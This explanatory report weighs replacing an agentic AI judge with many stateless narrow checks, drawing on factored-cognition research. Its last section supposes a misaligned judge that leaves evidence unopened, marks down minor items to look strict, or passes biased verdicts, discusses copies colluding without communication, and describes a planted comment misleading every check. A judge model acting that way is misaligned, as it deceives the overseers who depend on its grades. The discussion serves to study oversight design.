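# Replacing a single agentic judge with many stateless narrow checks

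## What is an agentic judge, and what are the narrow checks that would replace it?

Companies and researchers who build AI systems use language models to grade much of what those systems produce, a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge*. A program sends a language model a piece of work with grading instructions, and the model returns a score, a preference between two candidates or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic case as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the work, $C$ is whatever else the program supplies, such as a reference answer or examples of graded work, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training, so a judge's mistakes can affect much more than the work it graded.

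The main attraction of using a model as the judge is its low cost. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents tried to replicate published machine-learning papers. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, while a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini model graded one for about 66 dollars.

A judge also needs a written standard for the work, called a *rubric*, a term from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say its criteria should be explicit, clearly structured and divisible into independent units, and that someone else should be able to repeat the check. They also sort rubrics by level of detail. The coarsest yield a single overall judgement, finer ones score several dimensions such as clarity and accuracy, and the finest, called *checklists*, consist of yes/no propositions. PaperBench's rubrics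 are large checklists, with a total of 8,316 pass/fail requirements for 20 papers.

A *holistic judge* reads the work and grades it in one call. "Holistic" describes how the judge reads, and the judge may well fill in a checklist of a hundred items during that call.

### How an agentic judge works

A basic judge can use only what is in its prompt. That is often too little for judging an AI agent's work, because the agent's account of what it did may not match the state of the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing, distinguishes the *transcript*, the full record of a run, from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

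An *agentic judge* is a model that grades work over many steps. It can open files, query a database, search or run code, and it chooses what to look at next and remembers what it found. You et al. write this as a loop. The judge starts from a state $s_0$ that holds the work and the instructions. At each step $t$, a policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ based on the current state, the action returns an observation $o_t$, and an update rule combines them with the current state to give the next one, $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. When the process stops at step $T$, the verdict is $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. What the judge reads at step 30 can therefore depend on what it found at step 29, and the verdict depends on the accumulated state, including any mistakes the judge made along the way.

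*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a system that graded software written by AI agents, one stated requirement at a time. One module mapped the project's files and their dependencies. Another located the file that a requirement referred to, and others read that file, searched the code and extracted relevant passages from the long log of the developer agent's actions. An "ask" module then decided whether the software met the requirement. The initial design also had a module that planned the next steps and a memory of earlier verdicts. Both were removed after testing, because planning was unstable and memory made the judgements worse by letting an error in one verdict affect later ones.

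*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks and uses GPT-6.1 Sol as an agentic judge for 90 of them. The judge opens the files that the assistant created or changed and grades one criterion per turn, without seeing the reference answer.

People use "agentic" loosely for judges, as You and colleagues conceded in the January 2026 version of their survey. Their later version defines the term broadly enough to include any procedure with at least one targeted check whose result feeds the verdict, so a panel of independent single-question checkers, with a formula to combine their answers, would count. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) draws a clearer distinction between a *workflow*, in which code written in advance decides which model call happens when, and an *agent*, in which the model directs its own process. An agentic judge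 is an agent in this sense, and the design that would replace it is a workflow.

### The replacement

The replacement has three parts. A *splitter* breaks the large question into many small ones, a set of checks answers them in fresh model calls, and an *aggregation rule*, fixed beforehand, combines the answers into a grade.

The splitter can be a person or a model. Starace and colleagues wrote each PaperBench rubric with an author of the relevant paper over several weeks, and kept dividing requirements until they estimated that an expert could check each one in under fifteen minutes. In *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out multi-step workflows, a model drafts the rubric from the task instructions before evaluation begins, so that the criteria cannot drift towards a particular answer. Other splitters cut the finished text into *atomic claims*, statements that each carry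 one piece of information and can be verified independently. Because these claims cover only what the text contains, a splitter may add a *coverage check* for what the work leaves out.

A *narrow check* asks one small question, such as whether the work meets one requirement. For example, *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a test of exploration by AI agents, calls its judge separately for each of 21 criteria. Each call includes the criterion, the timeline of the agent's notes and the required reply format.

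A *stateless call* starts from a fresh context and leaves no memory for the next one. This takes no special engineering. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for programmers who call its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default. What looks like a conversation is a program that sends the whole earlier exchange again with every request, and a program that leaves the history out has a judge without memory. (Anthropic now also offers, in beta, to store the conversation on its side, but a programmer has to ask for it.)

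PaperBench combines its results in a weighted average, computed up a tree from the single requirements to the root. ShellBench uses *all-must-pass*, under which one failed check fails the whole work. The choice of rule matters a great deal. In one ShellBench task, which asked for a restaurant that suited a whole dinner party, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue but only 152 passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only the requirement to name the files behind their answer.

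### Narrow, stateless and non-agentic

These three properties tend to arrive together, and it is easy to credit one of them with the work of another. Each can occur without the others:

| Design | Narrow? | Stateless? | Agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh call reads the whole work and returns every verdict | No | Yes | No |
| One long conversation in which a program puts the questions in turn | Yes | No | No |
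| ShellBench's judge | Yes, one criterion per turn | No | Yes |
| A new agent for every requirement | Yes | Between requirements | Yes |
| PaperBench's judge | Yes | Yes | No |

If a panel of fresh narrow calls beats an agentic judge, any of the three changes may be responsible, and we cannot tell which by comparing the two complete designs.

Narrowness is also a matter of degree. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) describe a call by the set of decisions it must return, the evidence it gets and its budget. The size of that set is the *decision load*. Dividing $K$ requirements equally among $S$ calls gives each call a load of $K/S$, which may be one, four or thirty. When the task is to verify code, they measure a call's budget in tool uses, so a call with a small load can still look things up.

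### Splitting the questions and splitting the evidence

There are two ways to divide a judge's task. The first, *splitting the questions*, spreads the requirements across calls but gives every call all the work being judged. Akinwande and colleagues do this, as does *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for fabrication and related errors in legal AI agents. Its judge uses seven prompts, one for each family of error, and every prompt includes the agent's full record: final answer, intermediate reasoning, memory states and tool call results.

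*Splitting the evidence* means showing each call only part of the work. PaperBench's judge does this as well as splitting the questions. A submission is often too long for the model's context, so the model ranks the files by relevance and the check gets the top ten. The judge also limits the files by the kind of requirement. A check on whether the results match the paper gets the run's logs and outputs but not the source code, and a check on whether the code implements a method gets the source code but not the log.

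The difference is easy to miss because both designs use many small calls. If only the questions are split, every call includes all the evidence, so two files that contradict each other appear together. Splitting the evidence as well may leave no call that includes both files.

### An invented example

This report uses one invented example throughout. An AI agent has tried to reproduce a published experiment and has produced 100,000 tokens of code, logs and report (a token is a fragment of a word, so this is roughly 75,000 words). The work has to be judged against 116 requirements, which is the number of criteria for a PaperBench submission that Akinwande and colleagues use in one of their tests.

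An agentic judge might start by reading a claimed accuracy of 91 per cent in the report. It opens the training log to confirm the figure and finds that the run crashed a third of the way through. It then searches the code, finds 0.91 typed by hand into the plotting script, and marks down the six requirements that depended on that result. By then it has taken perhaps forty steps and opened half the files, and it judges many of the remaining requirements by the impression it has formed so far.

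In the narrow design, the splitter writes 116 questions in advance, and a fresh call answers each one without following leads from the others. One call checks whether the training script uses the paper's learning rate, another whether the report has a results table for every dataset, and another whether the reported accuracy is within a point of the published one. A program then combines the answers. Every requirement gets its own call, including the dull ones at the end of the list. Whether any call catches the typed-in figure depends on how the splitter worded the questions and whether the call that needed the log, the script and the report was given all three.

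The two kinds of splitting also differ in how much text the model has to read. If each of the 116 calls reads everything, the model reads 11.6 million tokens in total. Grouping the requirements in fours cuts that to 29 calls and 2.9 million tokens. If each of the 116 calls gets only 8,000 relevant tokens, the total is less than a million.

### Measuring how good a judge is

Most studies compare a judge's verdicts with those of human experts. A *false pass* is the acceptance of something that is wrong, and a *false fail* is the rejection of something that is right. Suppose that in the invented case an expert finds 100 of the 116 requirements met and 16 not met, and that a judge returns these verdicts:

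| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Judge: not met | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 116 |

The judge made 4 false passes out of a possible 16 (25 per cent) and 12 false fails out of a possible 100 (12 per cent). Its *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that match the expert's, is (88 + 12) / 116, or 86 per cent.

Now take a judge that passes everything without reading a line. It also agrees with the expert on 100 of the 116 requirements, so its accuracy is the same 86 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how often each party says "met". The formula is

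$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. For the judge in the table, $p_e$ = (92 × 100 + 24 × 16) / 116² = 0.71, and so kappa is (0.86 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), about 0.52. For the judge that passes everything it is exactly zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Zhuge and colleagues encountered the reverse of this problem. One coding agent they tested met few requirements, and a simple judge that rejected most of its work agreed with the human consensus 84 per cent of the time. The same judge's agreement fell to 65 per cent on the work of a second agent, which met about twice as many requirements.

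Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the mix of cases. A judge with the same two error rates as the one in the table would have a kappa of about 0.63 on work that met half of its requirements. Kappas are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same dataset.

Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots correct passes against false ones as the pass mark moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen met requirement scores higher than a randomly chosen unmet one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three met requirements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unmet ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the met requirement scores higher in five of the six pairs of one met and one unmet requirement, so AUC is 0.83. Akinwande and colleagues use AUC for code verification and kappa for grading, where the share of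 met requirements varies. Starace and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that were deserved with the share of deserving items it passed.

Errors in the expert labels affect all of these numbers. In Zhuge and colleagues' study, pairs of human evaluators disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of requirements before they discussed their differences.

### What is at stake

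If fresh calls and a formula replaced the agentic judge, each requirement would get its own check, a mistake in one verdict could not carry over to another, and anyone who doubted an answer could rerun that check alone. If the judge might be misaligned, it would also have no memory in which to carry a plan from one call to the next. But nothing in the new arrangement would decide to trace a suspicious number back to its source, which helps agentic judges do better on some kinds of work, and once the evidence is split, there may be no component that sees the whole work. The question of how much of a judgement about the whole can be rebuilt from judgements about its parts is older than these systems. Research on *factored cognition*, the attempt to do complex thinking through many small tasks whose workers each have little context, first studied it with human workers.

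## Can people who each see one piece judge the whole?

Factored cognition began as a proposed way to train models on tasks whose output no single person can judge. Developers can train a model on a task if they can recognise good work. If one person with many helpers could judge the output, and each helper needed to understand only a little, developers could use those judgments for training.

### HCH and amplification

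In January 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described an ideal way of answering hard questions. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best definition then available of a person's enlightened judgement, though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

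*Amplification* turns the ideal into a training method. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give a human expert $H$ several copies of a model $X$. To answer a question, $H$ asks the copies subquestions and uses their answers to write a reply. The team, written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, should do a little better than $X$ alone, so $X$ is trained to predict the team's replies. $H$ then works with the improved $X$, and the cycle repeats.

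One realistic example given for amplification is a judging task, comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Some copies of the model estimate costs, others check how well each design serves particular routes and groups of passengers, and others look for risks. This is much like a panel of narrow checks, except that the human can choose each subquestion after reading the earlier answers. The human also combines the answers, because trading cost against usefulness takes value judgements. A panel with prewritten questions and an aggregation rule has no human to choose follow-up questions or weigh the results.

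Christiano and colleagues also needed ten copies of a model working together to beat one copy by only a little, at whatever cost, because any improvement gives the model something to learn from. A panel meant to replace an agentic judge has to beat that judge at a price someone will pay. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding where an item ends up after someone applies the same shuffle dozens of times, and a hand-written program did the splitting. They said the experiments didn't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, and that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

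### Programmers in relay

Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, investigated whether people who each see one piece of a problem can judge the whole. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and during that time you can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also experience only 15 minutes each. That adds 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours. But the extra hours help with a question about supersymmetry only if someone can divide it into pieces that a person who has never studied physics can finish in 15 minutes.

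Ought wanted workers without memory for much the same reason that people now want stateless calls. In a 2018 presentation, its researchers described the human worker as a stateless map from what is on the screen to the next action, so that no unobserved state could build up. They worried most about problems that people normally solve after learning concepts slowly, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook.

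From September to November 2018, Ought tried a rough version of this with 103 volunteer programmers. They started 40 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, each of which would have taken one programmer alone 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the work. They solved four problems in 48 hours of total effort. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem they started, which is within the range a single programmer would have needed, but the effort was spread very unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five programmers in a row.

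Players found it hard to hand work over to the next player. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went better when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one wrong line of code was never fixed.

In its write-up, Ought concludes only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" on such puzzles than one person working alone. The players might have developed better strategies with practice, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison. Ought also notes that the players worked in sequence, each building on everything that came before, whereas its later software gave each person a separate subproblem. The relay removed memory at every handover, but only the time limit kept a player from seeing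 the whole problem.

### From doing the task to judging it

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of finished answers, which is called *factored evaluation*. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability out of tiny steps. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting any interesting task had produced enormous trees of subtasks. And a method for judging which of two answers is better can serve as a reward in training, whereas a demonstration only shows one way to behave.

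In the first version, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the full review proposed answers, one honest and the other meant to deceive. Nobody could fake quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge who also had to choose between an honest and a deceptive answer.

The trees still grew, and one reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants without producing an answer at the root after more than two months. Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge from play, but they did not, and skilled people made mistakes that could let the deceiver win. So Ought's researchers decided to simplify the task by writing out the whole argument beforehand and asking people only to check its steps.

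### Checking an argument one step at a time

The result was Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by William Saunders and five colleagues. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a *claim tree*, with the claim at the root, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert attached further quotations as rebuttals.

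Each judge saw only one step and did not see the review. Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was, assuming the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with about 200 characters of quotations supporting it and 200 against, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. In this report's terms, Ought split both the questions and the evidence, and used an all-must-pass aggregation rule.

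At least four people judged every step, each giving a probability. To combine these answers, Ought took a chosen percentile of them and compared it with a threshold. With a low percentile, the most sceptical judges decide the result. If four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, and the step fails at any threshold above that.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Some of these came from people who saw the bare claim with no argument at all. They did no better than chance, which is reassuring, since it means the claims did not give themselves away. The full trees had about four steps each. Their results depended heavily on the rule for merging answers:

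| Percentile taken | Threshold to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that passed. In the top row, the panel passed 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and failed 14 true ones. Cohen's kappa for that row is about 0.38. The accuracy in the bottom row is barely higher than the 0.51 that would result from failing every claim without reading it.

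The top row is also the most favorable, because Ought chose its settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 0.8, and few settings gave good results. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the trees, and picked claims that suited trees of this size. A shallower version, in which judges compared quotations directly with the root claim, reached an accuracy of 0.65 with its own fitted settings. The data don't show that the extra layer helped, and some judges in the deeper version had more text to read.

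The judgements were somewhat informative, since false arguments tended to contain a step that at least one judge found very weak. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. The average answer was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim.

### Why the judges went wrong

Ought looked more closely at the errors in the third row's setting. It lists nine false passes (the stated precision implies eight) and twelve false fails. In eight of the nine false passes, judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

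One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it: the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. None of these connects the excitement to the political statement, and the reviewer was in fact pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. A judge had to notice the missing connection, which is easy to overlook when reading quickly. The rebutting expert could not point it out either, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a review doesn't state what it leaves out.

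Other errors came from quotations that were misleading out of context. One expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the review's phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer was using these phrases to insult people in their twenties. Anyone with the full text could work this out, since one of the characters is a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

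Ought expressed the pattern in probabilities. Given only the quotation $q$, the claim $S$ looks likely, $P(S \mid q) > 0.6$. Given the whole text $t$ as well, it looks very unlikely, $P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$. The odds of $S$ fall from better than 3 to 2 to worse than 1 to 9, so the missing context shifts them against the claim by a factor of more than 13. A judge who sees only $q$ and believes $S$ has made no mistake in reasoning.

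Six of the twelve false fails had a related cause, ambiguous or indirect evidence. A reviewer may spend a paragraph describing a film's scenes in a way that makes it clear they liked it, yet no single sentence would persuade someone who saw only that sentence. The experts' mistakes in writing the claims or building the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve, including many of the other six.

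Ought proposed larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the form of claims, but it had already ended its work on factored evaluation. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, that work ended in late 2019, and Ought then built Elicit, which was first a forecasting tool and later a research assistant. A reader commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* considered the results inconclusive and could find no follow-up. The method continued with language models as the workers. In *AMA Ought*, a question-and-answer session from August 2022, the staff described splitting the question "Was this a double-blind study?" until a model only had to do a narrow check of the kind this report discusses, such as whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo.

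### Do most problems resist splitting?

The best-known attack on the whole programme came in 2022 from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who called his post a deliberately uncharitable rant that didn't reflect his considered opinion. He wrote that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people already knew that humans split cognitive work badly. He expected a business owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than an owner who knows what the business needs working with a lawyer who knows contracts, even though people have had centuries of practice and could make plenty of money by closing the gap. He likewise expected a designer who can program to do better than a product designer working with an engineer.

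Wentworth also cited the relay experiment, which he knew about partly from a participant. The participant said that the notes were mostly useless, and that progress came when one person, usually the same one, ignored them and solved the puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this account matched the official write-up. The account is consistent with the low success rate, but Ought had declined to draw Wentworth's conclusion from that rate.

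Wentworth thought some things split well, such as production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable products, and he was much more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he argued that a general strategy needs every subproblem to split, and that a single one that does not can make it fail. A commenter who had worked on hardware teams explained why that is likely. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, because the best fix for a problem with the laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may turn out to be a misunderstanding about what the customer wanted.

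Wei Dai, who also writes about alignment, replied that Wentworth was applying intuitions from institutions whose members want different things. Economic models of why firms and markets are inefficient depend on that assumption, and most of the inefficiency disappears without it. Copies of one person have no careers or departments to protect. Christiano and colleagues had given the same reason for expecting copies to coordinate more easily than a human team.

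Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do, until they put a price on infection risk and let everyone decide alone. They had lacked information about each other's costs. I find it hard to see how shared goals alone would supply that, and Dai did not insist that they would. He was himself sceptical of HCH and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

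Rohin Shah, who had predicted the relay's difficulties, added that if every worker is the same model, designing an elaborate way of working together takes the same effort whether ten copies use it or a million. A human organisation, by contrast, has to train each new member. Wentworth accepted this point.

Later work with language models supports both sides. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used separate model calls to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks. That takes 1,048,575 moves, and each call chose one. For every move the system kept sampling answers until one led by $k$ votes. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is one rival answer, the vote is right with probability

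$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes would give about a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four would give about a 99 per cent chance. Voting can therefore make small steps extremely reliable. But the puzzle's steps are already defined, and Meyerson and colleagues treat how to split a task well as a separate, open question. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models have only a weak tendency to divide long documents sensibly among helpers, and that a model needed extra training to learn to do so.

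### How much of this applies to a judge?

Nearly all of Wentworth's examples are about making something. Judging work that already exists avoids much of the difficulty. Two people can check separate requirements without agreeing on anything, because neither builds on the other's answer, while people designing parts of a machine have to agree on how the parts fit together. Shah's point about work that only has to be done once is also stronger for judging. A PaperBench rubric takes weeks to write, but it can be reused for every later attempt to replicate the same paper.

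Evaluation can still be difficult when it is divided among people. The 41-player relay failed because of a wrong line in code that already existed. Finding that line was an evaluation task, and a succession of programmers working in ten-minute turns failed at it. Ought's evaluation trees also became unmanageable. Checking is easier than doing when the standard is simple and the evidence is in one place, as in a Sudoku. With a large program or a long argument, people may have to understand the whole before they can find its flaw.

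Much depends on whether the text is split or only the questions. Ought deliberately kept the full review from its judges, so that a one-page text could stand in for work too large for anyone to read. If only the questions are split, every call has the whole text, and the "rich kids" quotation no longer misleads the judges. A language model can reread 100,000 tokens for each of 116 requirements, which a person could not do. But the judges of the claim about the banned film had the root claim and all four subclaims, which was everything they needed to see the gap, and they still missed it. More text would not obviously have helped them. A smaller question might have, such as whether what pleased the reviewer appears in any subclaim.

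When the evidence is also split, the objection applies in full, and voting does not fix the problem. Take the invented replication from the previous section, where someone typed an accuracy of 0.91 into the plotting script after the training run had crashed. A call that gets the report and the script, but not the log, gets two numbers that agree. If the log would have changed the verdict, and six calls in ten pass the item without it, then $p$ is 0.4, and a vote with a lead of three gets the right answer only about 23 per cent of the time. Repetition corrects careless mistakes, but here it makes the wrong answer more likely, because most calls make the same mistake for lack of the log.

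Dai's reply also needs care when the workers are models. Copies of one model may have no conflicts with each other, which removes office politics, but their shared aim may still differ from that of the people who rely on their verdicts. If the model prefers to pass bad work, every copy on the panel may share that preference.

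## Does removing memory make an untrusted judge safer?

A judge that favours passing bad work can do more damage in some designs than in others. Suppose the judge of the invented replication is a capable model with this bias. If it is an agentic judge, it can leave the training log unopened, so that its record never shows the crash. It can also mark down a few unimportant requirements early on to look strict, then pass the ones that matter. Even an honest agentic judge can go wrong if a comment in the third file it opens persuades it that someone has verified the results, because that belief stays in its context for the rest of the run.

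A fresh call asked whether the training script uses the paper's learning rate has much less room to mislead. Its prompt contains nothing about what other calls found, it doesn't choose its evidence, and it can't return to the question later. It can still give a false answer, but anyone who doubts it can look up the learning rate. Statelessness therefore prevents plans that a judge would have to hold in memory, but a bad disposition or an error that every call makes remains, because neither depends on memory.

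### Where the argument comes from

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers could get very advanced AI abilities from many bounded services instead of one agent with broad goals. An obvious objection is that the services might collude. Drexler answered with a list of conditions that make collusion hard, which he later republished in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. One of his points was that developers who want stable results tend to apply a fixed model to a series of problems, and so get "history-blind, single-move decisions". A panel of fresh calls to one model meets most of his conditions:

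| Condition that disrupts collusion | Does the panel meet it? |
|---|---|
| Many actors | Yes, 116 in the invented example |
| One defector is enough to spoil the scheme | Depends on the aggregation rule |
| Diverse actors | No, all are copies of one model |
| Little communication | Yes, the calls exchange no messages |
| Single decisions, with little view of what others do | Yes |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Partly, since a call can infer some of it from its prompt |

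If work must pass every check, collusion can't get bad work through when even one honest check detects a defect. But if the grade is a weighted average, collusion among only some of the checks may be enough to raise it.

Work on *myopia* supports a similar conclusion. A myopic system chooses each answer without regard to its later effects. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe deception as giving up reward now to get more later, as when a misaligned model behaves well in training so that people will deploy it. A system that never makes that trade should have no such motive to deceive. In their test case, a myopic agent should always press a button that adds 1 point in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next.

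Removing memory limits a call's information about the past, but it doesn't make the call myopic, which would limit how far it acts for the sake of the future. A call with no memory could still pass a piece of work because it predicts that developers will train the next model on it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Every query would go to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier ones, because a persistent internal state gives a system awareness of its situation and may lead to hidden goals. They also note that a developer could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query, which is almost exactly the loop an agentic judge runs.

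Bengio and colleagues rely on more than the missing memory. They would also train the system on fixed data, with no feedback from the world. They expect that a hidden agent could try to work out its situation from the wording of a question, so they suggest leaving any mention of the AI out of the query, or asking for the answer in a hypothetical world where the AI's output has no effect. A narrow check can partly follow the first suggestion, since a question about a learning rate doesn't have to mention who did the work or what the grade is for, though the work itself may reveal both.

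### What isolation does in experiments

Two experiments from 2023 tested whether a model does better when it can't see text that might mislead it, which is a more modest benefit than protection against scheming. Both used models that are now several generations old.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) compares three ways for a model to reason through 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The goal was for the model's stated reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. With *chain of thought*, the model reasoned step by step in one context. With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it wrote and answered subquestions, still in one context. With *factored decomposition*, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context,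 and a final call used the answers to choose an option.

In one test, the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. If the answer rarely changes, the model is probably ignoring its own reasoning. In another, they added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
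|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column separates the effect of splitting from that of isolation. On planted mistakes, writing subquestions accounts for most of the change, and isolation adds only five points. But when the prompt suggested a wrong answer, subquestions in a single context made the model more suggestible, and it became less so only when it answered them in contexts that left the suggestion out. A different bias, in which every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its answer, had little effect on any of the three methods.

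Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the missing context, which probably explains part of the drop.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model repeats its own errors when they are in its prompt. Llama 65B drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft, answered them and revised. In the *joint* version, the model answered the questions with the draft in its prompt. In the *factored* version, it answered each question in a separate prompt without the draft. On biographies, a factual accuracy score rose from 55.9 without checking to 60.8 with the joint version and 63.7 with the factored one. Hiding the draft helped, but the larger gain, to 71.4, came from additional calls that were given the draft again and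 explicitly told to check it against each question and answer for contradictions.

For the list questions, such as naming politicians born in Boston, another version used one call to answer all the checking questions without seeing the draft. On the harder of two sets, 15 per cent of the listed names were correct with the draft in view, 21 per cent with one call and no draft, and 22 per cent with a separate call for each question. On the easier set, the single call did better than separate calls, at 36 per cent against 32. Each set had only about 55 questions, so neither difference between the single call and separate calls means much. The benefit seems to come mainly from hiding the earlier conclusion, and much less from giving each question its own call.

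### The same disposition in every call

Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that, on the harder list questions, separate calls still did worse when the question already contained the claim. With open questions, such as where someone was born, 22 per cent of the names produced were correct, compared with 19 per cent with yes/no questions that stated the claim. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated fact whether or not it was true. A panel that works through a yes/no checklist may have the same tendency in every call.

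Stateless calls can all tend to say yes without a plan or any messages between them. A worse tendency, such as a bias towards passing work by models from the judge's own family, could operate in the same way. The judge in the earlier worked example passed 4 of the 16 unmet requirements. A bias that doubled this rate would pass 8, even if every call were stateless.

Myopia doesn't rule this out either. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent can be myopic about any goal, including the goal of not pressing the button. A judge whose only aim in each call is to return "met" would be perfectly myopic but useless.

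They also describe how copies might cooperate without communicating. Suppose each agent facing the button expects its predecessor to reason exactly as it does. If they all press, each gets 1 point and loses 10 because of the predecessor's press, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that cares only about its own episode may therefore refrain, because it treats its choice as evidence of what the predecessor did. A commenter on the essay objected that standard reinforcement learning would train this behaviour out of reward-seeking models if the training environments contained such dilemmas. For a judge, a simple bias seems the more likely problem, since it requires no reasoning about copies.

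Drexler proposed countering similarity by using systems with different histories and opposed aims. A panel of models from several developers would come closer to that than copies of one model, but models from different developers also share many errors, which makes their separate votes less useful.

### The work under review reaches every check

If every call reads the whole work, the work's producer can address all of them at once. Suppose the agent in the invented replication has left a comment in the plotting script stating that an auditor confirmed the 91 per cent figure. An agentic judge that accepts the comment will rely on it in later steps. In a panel, the comment has to mislead each call separately, but every call runs the same model on the same comment, so if it misleads one call, it will probably mislead many.

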